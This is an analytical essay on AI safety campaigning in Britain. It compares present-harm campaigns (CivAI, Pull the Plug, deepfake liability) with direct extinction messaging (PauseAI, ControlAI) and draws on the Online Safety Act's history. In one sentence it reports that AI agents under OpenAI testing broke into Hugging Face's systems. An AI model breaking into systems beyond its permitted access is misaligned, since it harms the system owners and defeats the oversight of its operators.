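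CivAI's reported results are mostly the reactions of people who saw or used the demonstrations. Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, showed the tool to election officials in all 15 counties. He said more people told him they now understood, and that seeing a deepfake of oneself "changes you". Lowenthal called the presentation a wake-up call. But both men had already chosen to help CivAI, and neither linked the demonstration to a particular law or vote.

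CivAI has since added a demonstration of how AI could increase the threat of biological attacks, its clearest step from a present harm towards catastrophic risk. An official who has seen a convincing deepfake of his own face may take a later warning more seriously. He can inspect a deepfake for himself, but most officials would have to trust CivAI or other experts on whether an AI system's advice would really help someone make a weapon.

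### PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug

PauseAI began in 2023 as a movement to stop development of the most advanced AI models until people know how to build them safely. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, wants a worldwide pause under an international agency. It presents itself as concerned with human-level and superhuman AI, and treats worries about jobs or autonomous weapons partly as a way to draw attention to the risk of extinction. PauseAI UK has also lobbied on more immediate issues. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. It has also started a campaign for a law that would make AI developers liable for harm, both because of the law's effect on safety and because the campaign might bring the group influence.

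PauseAI UK talks openly about extinction. In its press release for the February march, PauseAI (2026) quoted Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50% if companies build superintelligence. The release cited no survey for that range. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Both statements can be true, since an expert may think superintelligence is very dangerous but a long way off. However, the press release does not show how much experts disagree.

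Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. The group wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In these assemblies, ordinary people hear from experts before deciding. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes the group as not against technology or AI. Lurken told Transformer that the ethics and safety sides both had good points, and that there was no need to set present effects against less likely but very serious ones.

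### The London march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI and Pull The Plug advertised the same march with different demands. PauseAI called it an "AI Safety March" and told supporters that top scientists feared human extinction. It wanted the heads of the AI companies to back a "pause in principle", meaning that each would stop if every competitor also stopped and independent auditors checked them all. PauseAI counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as already persuaded, so only OpenAI and Anthropic remained among the top three companies. Pull The Plug complained on its sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, that a few technology companies were stripping people's lives of creativity, security and connection, and it demanded citizens' assemblies.

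Other groups joined the march, including Assemble, which also promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise. It started at OpenAI's London office and passed the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google.

#### How many people came

PauseAI said that more than 300 people marched. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote in *March Against the Machines* (Extinction Rebellion UK, 2026) that she had marched with "thousands of other people".

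Transformer estimated 300 people at the march's peak and reported Pull the Plug's own figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. These figures are compatible, because people come and go during an afternoon and some may have attended only the discussion. No such difference in method accounts for the volunteer's "thousands", which she did not explain, and other people's estimates agree with the organisers'. One marcher, in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), guessed 300 and was 80% confident that the true number was between 200 and 500. Another blogger, sayyesdono, wrote of a few hundred in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. Even a text headed "XR UK", the usual abbreviation for Extinction Rebellion UK, gives nearly 300 in the copy sent to a mailing list by Salleh (2026), in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*.

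A few hundred people marched, and the word "thousands" is almost certainly wrong. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer said it was the largest in the UK, but tiny compared with London's big protests on other causes. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

It is harder to say which group brought the marchers. PauseAI UK thought that it and Pull the Plug were equally represented. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a marcher thought half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's, while a commenter on the post guessed there were three Pull the Plug supporters for each one from PauseAI. Organisers were handing out placards, so the placards show little about why anyone came.

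#### Who spoke, and about what

PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk. Maxime Fournes, who heads the international organisation, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down. His colleague Irina Tavera warned of autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the arrival of nuclear weapons, when states also had to choose between cooperation and competition.

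Most of the other speakers talked about other subjects. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action in Britain against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies to protect its jobs, its data and its children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. Marchers told Transformer about the water used by data centres and the copying of artists' work. One of them, a picture-book maker, had spent six hours making a flag describing AI as "the thief of everything".

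After the march, people sat at about a dozen tables to discuss what worried them and what to do about it. At one table three people were mostly worried about extinction and three about other things, according to *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*. That table's summary put extinction first in a long list, as did the final summary for the whole room. Another table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

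Some marchers disliked the mixture, for opposite reasons. One, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that general hostility to big technology companies had overshadowed that warning. The marcher still favoured PauseAI but was doubtful about attending another joint protest with a group they disliked. Another, the blogger sayyesdono, heard too much "doomer" talk and thought the speakers were repeating the industry's hype by describing AI as immensely powerful. Two bloggers may not represent the crowd, but their complaints show that both groups' views were aired. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied to the first post that diluting the message had done little harm and that turnout had gone up.

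The march's message also changed as other people retold it. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's account does not mention AI wiping out humanity. When a passer-by asked about her biggest fears, she thought first of warfare and surveillance, but she told him about data centres because they were easier to explain to a stranger. In the Italian press, Guglielmi's *Londra, in piazza contro l'intelligenza artificiale* presented the event as a PauseAI protest and listed its main concerns as lost jobs, deepfakes, unauthorised use of creative work and the energy used by data centres. The article gave PauseAI publicity but attached its name to the kind of message Pull the Plug promotes.

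### The two groups later in 2026

PauseAI grew fastest after alarming news about AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Weekly volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 after the first event and reached 681 in the week of the second, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of what appears to be an October Guardian report. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. That figure probably counts all supporters, not just volunteers. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only two people had attended its first protest in 2023.

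Those events also brought people to Pull the Plug. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning alarmed her about catastrophic risk, even though the group mostly campaigns on existing harms. Miller found the reverse when he handed out PauseAI leaflets in south London, where people talked to him about pupils' declining ability to think and careless AI-assisted work in offices. Young people more often talked to him about AI "killing everyone". New recruits do not seem to choose a group based on the leaders' distinction between present harms and catastrophic risk.

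The groups disagree about tactics, however. In October Emma filmed two other Pull the Plug members unfurling a banner at a London hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. Pull the Plug had about 300 members by then and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Its tactics had attracted publicity, including 153,000 Instagram likes for a member's outburst at an AI conference. Fournes called such direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicted that AI companies would use it to portray the whole movement as criminal. PauseAI can't control what Pull the Plug does after a joint march, but the public may well confuse the two groups.

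By the end of the year PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug were organising separate marches. On 21 November PauseAI UK led hundreds of people from near the BBC's central London office to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) named no other organiser. Pull the Plug planned to march from the BBC on 5 December, under the name the two groups had shared in February. Its *Let People Control AI* invited anyone concerned about AI and listed misinformation, surveillance, data centres and harm to women and minorities among its reasons, without mentioning extinction. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* form let marchers choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The group also planned to discuss the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. The February march had not led to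 a permanent coalition, though nothing in either group's announcements suggests a quarrel.

### What each approach costs

Working on both subjects takes money. PauseAI UK runs on around £100,000 a year, while the Future of Life Institute planned to spend about that much every six weeks on online content alone. A large organisation can hire lawyers to analyse deepfake bills and other people to campaign on superintelligence, and it decides what each project tells the public. It still has to persuade its partners on a project that it cares about their problem for its own sake.

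An alliance with a present-harms group takes less work, because each side brings its own supporters and knowledge. PauseAI UK drew a larger crowd in February without having to become expert in data centres or copyright. But it gave up much of its control over the speeches, and some people who saw or read about the march never learned that PauseAI's main worry was extinction.

CivAI demonstrates present harms to officials. It controls what they see and needs neither a mass membership nor a coalition. But because it makes no policy demands, an official can leave a demonstration worried about deepfakes and do nothing about more advanced models, or support a law that CivAI's founders would think useless.

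Keeping to one issue leaves the least room for misunderstanding. ControlAI moved toward this approach after its deepfake campaign ended in June 2024, and PauseAI's name ties it to its main demand even when it marches with others. Placards at its November march read "AI is an extinction threat" and "Just don't build AGI", meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities. The three marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* all spoke of extinction, and one called cyber security important but separate. PauseAI UK had hoped its next big protest would be at least twice the size of the February one. The turnout figure of "hundreds" is too vague to show whether it was, and the autumn's news would have helped turnout with or without a partner.

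## The view that campaigns on present harms prepare the ground for catastrophic-risk policy

The usual defence of a campaign like ControlAI's is that success against a present harm makes it easier to win laws against catastrophic risk later. Miotti and Wasil hinted at this at the end of their policy paper. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the case at greater length in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They believe AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, but they think campaigners should start with the harms that people already notice. They write that campaigning on everyday harms "is not sufficient in itself, but it is necessary".

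### Four ways it could work

Supporters of this view rely on four mechanisms, and any one of them could work while the others fail.

Scandals over deepfakes or chatbots could move AI higher among the problems that people think important. Politicians find it harder to ignore a subject that angers many voters. For this to help against catastrophic risk, voters would have to blame AI or the companies that build it, and not just the person who misused it. A parent angry about a fake nude image may want the boy who made it expelled and give no thought to how companies train their models. The anger would also have to last until someone proposed a law on advanced AI systems.

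Laws on present harms could create regulators and liability rules that later governments could extend. Giving a new duty to a regulator that already has staff and can impose fines is easier than creating a regulator during a crisis. But a later government has to want the extension, and the original law has to cover developers, because a law that punishes only users gives nobody the power to inspect a model.

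AI safety advocates could gain allies through joint work. After a year of campaigning alongside ControlAI, a women's organisation would know the staff and might endorse their next proposal. It would do so only if it had come to share their worry about catastrophe or if the proposal also helped women. It would probably refuse if it felt that ControlAI had used it.

Early wins could also build a group's skill and standing. ControlAI was less than four months old when it published its deepfake demands. Drafting amendments and meeting legislators on a popular subject would have taught its staff how to do the same on an unpopular one. A group could gain these benefits without a new law, so ControlAI's list of supportive legislators might have been useful in itself. But an MP who welcomed help against sexual deepfakes might be less receptive to the same group's warnings that AI could kill everyone.

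### Why extinction is hard to campaign on

Trippenbach and colleagues put most weight on salience, the attention the public pays to an issue. They argue that when salience is low, officials and organised interests mostly decide what happens, and the technology industry has a powerful lobby. They therefore want a public movement. In June 2025 they surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about humans losing control of AI, but this has not produced mass protest.

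Their explanation begins with people's reluctance to think about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. People may therefore notice a warning that AI will kill everyone but then dismiss it.

Most people also greatly underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles ten times becomes about a thousand times larger. Many people who warn about superintelligence assume that AI will help build better AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. A forecast of disaster within a few years sounds absurd to someone who underestimates that kind of growth.

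Finally, people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films have depicted one, but this may make the danger seem like fiction.

The suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, led to a lawsuit over a chatbot, and any parent can imagine losing a child. Google searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero, even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, but they rose in late August 2025, when the press covered AI-related suicides. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a vivid story can raise concern whether or not such deaths are common. This helps campaigners, but it can also mislead the public about the risk.

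The authors concede that they borrowed these psychological explanations from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to warnings about AI. The explanation based on fear of death also fits their own examples badly. The Raine story was about death, and people sought it out. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also affected public opinion and policy. The authors reply that its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on personal experience, so fear of death explains little. It also suggests that campaigning on extinction could become easier after a serious AI accident. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups in 2026 rose most after a researcher warned that AI could kill everyone, although a few hundred recruits are weak evidence about the general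 public.

### From everyday worries to "policy demand"

The same survey found that 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Jobs and children were also the most persuasive themes in the authors' message test, and extinction was the least persuasive.

Trippenbach and colleagues think the public sees AI mainly as one of several things that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. Parents, office workers and people worried about misinformation may therefore all press for action on AI for different reasons. Politicians who hear from all these groups face what Trippenbach and colleagues call "policy demand". They compare this to environmental policy, in which air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually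 became parts of one agenda. They offer the comparison as a heuristic, not a prediction.

Politicians could respond to suicides linked to chatbots by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers. None of these measures applies only to suicide. Once a company has to let auditors check whether its chatbot endangers children, a government can ask them to check whether the company's next model would help someone make a weapon. The authors write that "the same regulatory scaffolding" could serve against both kinds of harm.

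People who are worried do not always demand that government act. Focus group participants cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom thought of political action, and many believed it was up to them to retrain. The claim that public campaigns on everyday harms are "necessary" is also too strong. If officials and organised interests decide the issues that voters ignore, a group that persuades enough officials could win without a mass movement.

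### Focusing events and the Online Safety Act

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that forces a problem onto the political agenda. Some people who want AI campaigns to start with present harms cite the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl, as an example. They argue that it led to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the harm she suffered.

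Molly was 14 when she took her own life. Bailey's *Social war* gives the date as 21 November 2017. Her father said in January 2019 that social media was partly to blame, after he found content about depression and suicide on her Instagram account, Press Gazette reported. The Independent quoted a coroner's 2022 finding that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The Online Safety Act, which became law in 2023, also covers search engines and material such as terrorist content and images of child abuse.

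Official records show that the policy began before the case. The culture secretary, Bradley (2017), announced a green paper on internet safety on 11 October 2017, about six weeks before Molly died. Woodhouse (2019) reports in *Social media*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that in May 2018 the government promised a white paper on legislation. Molly's father first spoke publicly eight months after that promise.

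The central idea of the law also came from elsewhere. In 2018 Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a trustee of the charity Carnegie UK, proposed a statutory duty of care that would make social media companies responsible for reducing foreseeable harm on their services. The government adopted the idea in its April 2019 white paper, which also proposed an independent regulator. The plan was broad from the start, covering terrorism, hate crime, disinformation and child sexual exploitation.

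Publicity about Molly's death put pressure on ministers. PoliticsHome reported in *'Above the law' social media firms face crackdown over teen harm* that they promised new measures after the outcry. It also noted that her case and the live-streamed attack on mosques in Christchurch were dominating the headlines by the time the white paper appeared.

The inquest came later still, when the Bill was already before Parliament. Liz Truss's government had paused the Bill in early September 2022. On 13 October, the coroner sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government and four technology companies (Walker 2022, *Molly Russell*). He recommended that ministers consider a regulator and legislation, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022), but ministers had proposed both three years earlier. The inquest was more useful as an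 argument against further delay, and Carter used it that way in *No time to waste in safeguarding children online* (2022). The family's charity, the Molly Rose Foundation, made a similar argument in *Senior Coroner Andrew Walker Issues His Report To Prevent Future Deaths*, urging Parliament to pass an imperfect Bill and strengthen it later.

That autumn the government narrowed the Bill by removing a large part that dealt with harm to adults, and the revised version concentrated on children (Bowie, *Meet Maeve Walsh*, 2024). The provision most clearly due to bereaved families is narrower still, requiring companies to give parents a way to obtain information after a child has died (5Rights Foundation, *Online Safety Act fact sheet*, 2025).

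The case therefore supports a weaker claim than the people who cite it make. A focusing event can add urgency to a law that experts and officials have already designed, and help prevent it from being dropped when ministers hesitate. The case offers little evidence that public anger made the law broader. The process was also slow. *Regulatory capacity capture*, a case study of British platform regulation, found that the Bill repeatedly stalled despite sustained political support, and six years passed between the green paper and the Act. That may be too long for AI safety advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years.

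The same history is better evidence that campaigns can build alliances and standing. In 2018 Woods and Perrin brought in Maeve Walsh, a former civil servant, who built up a network of groups campaigning on child protection, extremism, disinformation and fraud. Each group saw how a duty of care could serve its own purpose. They met online every couple of weeks to share research and news from Westminster, and kept meeting after the Act passed. Bowie reports that Walsh and Woods now have a close working relationship with Ofcom, which enforces the Act. But these groups stayed on one subject, whereas an AI safety group would need to keep its reputation while moving from deepfakes to a much more disputed danger.

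### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reason

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had recommended similar cooperation between people concerned with AI's near-term and long-term effects. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy and set aside their disagreement about why it is right. This kind of agreement suits cases where a practical problem needs attention now and people are unlikely to settle their disagreement soon. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

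Stix and Maas thought disinformation would be a good subject for one, since people need to be able to tell what is true whatever AI risk they fear most. They base their case for unity partly on history. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete aims and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty, whereas a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s may have weakened that field's influence on policy. Stix and Maas chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often unity succeeds.

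Developer liability for deepfakes fits the idea well. Suppose a bill makes the developer of an image model liable for sexual deepfakes unless it took reasonable steps to prevent them. Several groups could support the bill without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. A women's organisation supports it because fewer women would suffer abuse. An actors' union supports it hoping that its members will later be able to sue companies that sell voice-cloning tools. An AI safety group supports it because it wants developers to study what their models can do before releasing them, and courts to get used to holding developers responsible.

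Their disagreement would matter again once ministers offered a compromise. If the government dropped developer liability and banned apps that undress people in photographs, the women's organisation would get much of what it wanted, but the AI safety group would lose the only part relevant to advanced models. Something similar happened with the Online Safety Bill, when the children's charities kept their main provisions and groups concerned with the abuse of adults lost many of theirs.

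Stix and Maas foresaw this difficulty and warned that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out in advance where the common ground ends. Acting quickly may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. And if the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", they have postponed their argument without gaining a usable law. Stix and Maas therefore advise them to agree on specific measures. ControlAI's demands largely met that standard, since they specified who would be liable and for what.

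### When the law or the remedy does not fit

Even a good deepfake law might do little about catastrophic risk. Liability makes companies pay after they have caused harm. Hundreds of claims over sexual images would gradually establish which precautions are reasonable, but a catastrophe might happen only once, cost more than the company owns, or leave nobody to sue.

The regulator that Woods and Perrin proposed has a similar limitation. It would agree on a test for a harm, measure the harm, have the company spend money to reduce it, and then measure again. That works for bullying, which happens every day, but not for human extinction caused by AI, where there are no repeated cases to count. A regulator could test for warning signs, such as whether a model deceives the people examining it, but this takes expertise that a social media regulator may not have.

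A law's scope can also be too narrow. The white paper's duty of care applied to services where users share content or communicate with each other. It would not have covered a company training a dangerous model that nobody outside the company could use yet. Walsh herself told Bowie that the Labour government should regulate AI more assertively and put safeguards in place from the start. According to Pinsent Masons, a parliamentary committee was still asking in 2026 how well the online safety rules could respond to new technologies.

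Supporters can reply that legal ideas often move from one subject to another. Woods and Perrin modelled their duty of care on laws such as the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The internet lawyer Graham Smith objected that the owner of a building is responsible for what people do there, not for what they say, and that a similar duty would lead websites to remove lawful speech as a precaution. Woodhouse describes both positions. Ministers adopted the duty anyway. Smith's objection would be weaker against a duty on AI developers to prevent physical harm, such as an AI-run cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

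Public pressure can also lead to the wrong remedy. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, thinks this has happened repeatedly in Britain. *The social media policy ratchet* (Killock, 2026) starts with the internet filters of 2013, which blocked harmless advice along with pornography. When the filters disappointed people, the government turned to what became the Online Safety Act, which led to age checks. Users evade the checks, so campaigners demand stricter ones, while the algorithms that promote harmful posts remain much the same. Killock would rather let people choose their own algorithm or take their contacts with them to another network.

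Killock's organisation campaigns to change the Act, and his diagram of cause and effect is his own interpretation. But the law has continued to develop in the direction he describes. An Act of April 2026 amended it to deal with children's access to online services. The government resisted an immediate ban on social media for under-16s but committed itself more clearly to future action, according to DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026). The Act has also provoked the kind of opposition that can undo a reform, including a petition against it that gathered 550,138 signatures, according to Westminster Brief.

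AI policy could go the same way. After a child's death, a government might set an age limit for chatbots and consider the matter closed, without requiring anyone to test the most powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this danger and also fear that the industry would dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

They answer that campaigners should treat each scandal as evidence that AI needs general oversight, and keep pressing after a first success. Others who share their view would have the public make a harm impossible to ignore and specialists write the law. The Online Safety Act gives this approach some support, because Woods, Perrin and Walsh had a proposal ready and advised MPs and peers on amendments, though their work did not save the provisions for adults.

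The advice is also hard to follow, because campaigners would be tempted to accept a ban on undressing apps alone. Such a ban would have few open opponents, while many would oppose a rule requiring every developer of a powerful model to submit to outside testing, and frightened parents might not see what that rule had to do with their children. Supporters can say that the ban would at least protect some people from abuse, which is worth doing in itself. But an advocate who took up deepfakes mainly to prevent a catastrophe would have spent a year or more without getting closer to that aim.

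## The view that campaigners should speak about extinction directly

By the end of 2024 ControlAI had stopped campaigning on present harms, and it now speaks only about the danger of extinction from superintelligence. Gabriel Alfour (2026), who devised the group's present strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, defended that choice in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* and attacked organisations that still avoid the subject. He thinks that politicians have done little about extinction because hardly anyone has told them about it, and that campaigns about other issues do not change this.

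### Lawmakers who had never heard of it

Before the plan began, many policy experts warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, because these ideas lay outside the "Overton window", the range of policies that people in politics treat as respectable. Some advised the group to concentrate on "current issues". Alfour says the experts were wrong, but he does not name them, so readers cannot judge how common the advice was or exactly what the experts meant.

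Alfour divides political work into four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets the public's attention with advertisements and politicians' attention with cold emails. It then briefs the politicians, and has published long explanations for everyone else. Persuasion means getting people to care, and Alfour calls it "literally the easiest step" because politicians want to stay alive like everyone else. Action is harder because most legislators have little power on their own, so the group has to find something useful that each can do. Alfour wrote that ControlAI had so far worked mostly on attention and information and was moving straight to action.

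ControlAI made the same diagnosis in a fundraising appeal in April 2026. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. In most of them, no one had explained extinction risk to the lawmaker before, and the lawmaker did not know of the 2023 statement signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. The three writers blame experts and company leaders for saying too little in public. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI had once written that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman did not correct him and talked about employment.

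The meetings are good evidence that many lawmakers lacked the information, but weaker evidence that persuasion is easy. A politician may care about human survival and still doubt that AI threatens it, and Alfour's definition of persuasion leaves out that doubt. One reader of his essay pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been out for months and that many important people seemed to have read it. The reader argued that if information were enough, their behaviour should have changed more.

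The same reader thought that information might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that legislators would have to really believe in the danger to pass a law that cost companies a lot of money. A defender of the plan replied that it aimed for a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. Trying such a series is a sensible way to find out who is right, because the plan should stall at the harder actions if persuasion is the real obstacle.

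### The Direct Institutional Plan

In March 2025, ControlAI began its plan to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, although it counts results from December 2024. In Britain, its staff ask the legislators they brief to support a public statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The statement does not call for an international ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's main demand, so an MP could sign it while opposing a ban.

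By the time of Alfour's essay, the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had become supporters. The House of Lords had also held two debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour credits the campaign with both. By 5 May the group had 125 supporters, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

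In March, MPs from more than one party had proposed an amendment that *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes as the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. This goes further than signing a statement, although a proposed amendment is not a law. Ordinary supporters also sent more than 10,000 emails in the UK. The emails alone won over an estimated five to ten legislators, so most of the support came from ControlAI's own briefings.

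The group believes it can repeat these results elsewhere because the method does not depend on well-connected staff. Its best evidence is from Canada, where one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Andrea Miotti (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Miotti testified at them, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in total, and the number in Canada and Germany had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

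Members of the US Congress are harder to meet. Miotti and colleagues report that ControlAI, with about one staff member, had briefed 18 of them and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. ControlAI describes its American work as strictly non-partisan. Connor Leahy, who had been warning about extinction on television since 2023, moved to Washington to lead that work.

These figures come mostly from ControlAI and do not give a clear success rate. The February figures, 112 supporters and about 150 lawmakers briefed, suggest a rate of roughly three in four, but in April the group said that one in two had supported the campaign after a briefing. The lower rate might include lawmakers outside Britain. Neither rate includes people who ignored the first email, and those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject. One reader asked for this missing number to estimate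 whether a larger team could win over a majority of MPs.

### How much the signatures prove

A critic in the comments on Alfour's essay counted about 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters, or about 5% of the 650 MPs. He looked up five of them at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing about AI or remarks on deepfakes, the chatbot Grok undressing women in pictures, and the climate effects of data centres. He doubted that any MP ranked an AI takeover among their top five political issues.

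For comparison, he cited a parliamentary motion of 3 February on the harm chatbots can do to children and vulnerable adults. Thirty-three MPs had signed it, about as many as had signed ControlAI's statement. He concluded that plenty of MPs dislike AI and that 35 signatures were not hard to get. The Lords debates did not impress him either, because he understood the Lords to have little power and to debate five to ten issues every working day. Other readers disagreed. The director of CeSIA, a French group that also tries to raise awareness of AI risk, called the result impressive.

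Alfour replied that he had not written an impact report. He said experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and that the briefings, signatures and debates showed they would. He has good evidence for that narrower claim. ControlAI's deepfake campaign won the support of 64 legislators in about six months, a pace only slightly faster than that of the extinction campaign, which won 112 in about fourteen. Deepfakes were a popular subject, so the extinction campaign did surprisingly well. But the similar pace also suggests that many legislators will sign a reasonable statement on almost any worrying aspect of AI.

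Later numbers partly address the critic's objection. By May about 46 MPs had signed, or 7% of the Commons. Miotti and colleagues had also begun to count public statements that lawmakers made after a briefing and that mentioned extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. By April they had counted 21 such statements in the UK, compared with 120 supporters. Even if each statement came from a different supporter, fewer than one in five supporters had spoken out.

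Alfour also claimed more broadly that ControlAI's approach works better than other organisations' approaches. He uses "the Spectre" to mean the AI safety community's habit of always finding some alternative to telling people plainly about extinction. His examples include safety jobs at AI companies, organisations that test AI models, and think tanks that hardly ever mention extinction to policymakers. He thinks people keep doing this because they fear sounding extreme and have ties to the companies, not because anyone chose the pattern.

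The critic was glad that ControlAI had given up deepfakes and agreed that a focus on current issues often leads to dishonest scaremongering. But he distinguished that focus from seeking smaller steps against extinction risk, such as better tests of advanced models or more support for the UK's AI Security Institute. An organisation can be open about extinction and still think such steps are more achievable than a moratorium. He noted that Ben Lake's speech had relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, one of the organisations that test models. ControlAI's figures show how many lawmakers it reached, but not how its effect compares with that of better testing.

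### Why ControlAI leaves other harms out

Miotti and colleagues argue that a general dislike of AI is not enough and can even do harm. To ban superintelligence, countries would have to slow general-purpose AI and give up some economic and military advantages, and governments would be tempted by half-measures at every stage. Miotti and colleagues think that only the belief that superintelligence threatens human survival could make a government resist that temptation.

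They use the environmental movement as a warning, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues used it as a hopeful comparison. They argue that environmental campaigners welcomed anyone who felt good about the environment, became tied to anti-capitalist groups and ended up opposing nuclear power and carbon capture, which could have helped limit climate change. Their claim that environmental efforts have generally failed is too sweeping, since governments did agree to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But that agreement had a narrow aim, so it supports their advice to stay focused.

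A reader asked what would happen if the coalition that banned superintelligence included opponents of technology in general who then used their new power to ban other things. Miotti agreed that this could happen and thought it would be bad, though better than extinction. He said that ControlAI does not support a universally anti-technology coalition, which is one reason it talks only about superintelligence. In its statement to MPs, ControlAI praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine, and Miotti expects powerful AI systems to exist even after a ban.

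This concern applies more to a protest like the London march of February 2026, where speakers criticised technology companies on many grounds, than to the deepfake coalition, whose members could support a ban on deepfakes without opposing AI. But a group that talks only about extinction loses people who would join out of concern for their jobs or their children. Miotti and colleagues accept this because they expect the fear of extinction to unite people across parties and countries. Their experience so far is mostly with lawmakers, who can ask questions in a private meeting. Most voters would see only an advertisement, and in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, the extinction message persuaded people least.

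Other readers feared that the message could make things worse. One argued that Elon Musk's worry about extinction helped lead him to co-found OpenAI, so powerful people who hear that AI is dangerous may decide to build it first. A government might do the same and start an arms race, the reader said. ControlAI's side replied that Altman was an entrepreneur and Anthropic's Dario Amodei a researcher, and that both had continued in their professions. It added that democratic decisions involve many more people, which should favour caution if those people understand the risk. The critic answered that politicians also seek power by profession.

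Both sides rely on a few examples, and the outcome may depend on what politicians come to believe. Politicians who think their own country could control superintelligence have a reason to race for it, while those who think nobody could control it have a reason to stop everyone, including themselves. ControlAI therefore has to argue in its briefings that nobody could control superintelligence, as well as that it is powerful.

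### The deepfake campaign in hindsight

Alfour describes ControlAI's campaigns on deepfakes, the Bletchley summit and the EU AI Act as short campaigns run "to get things going funding-wise". He says they addressed extinction but also many other things. The group then raised money for a long campaign on superintelligence. It tried traditional methods, could not tell how much difference it was making, and turned to the Direct Institutional Plan.

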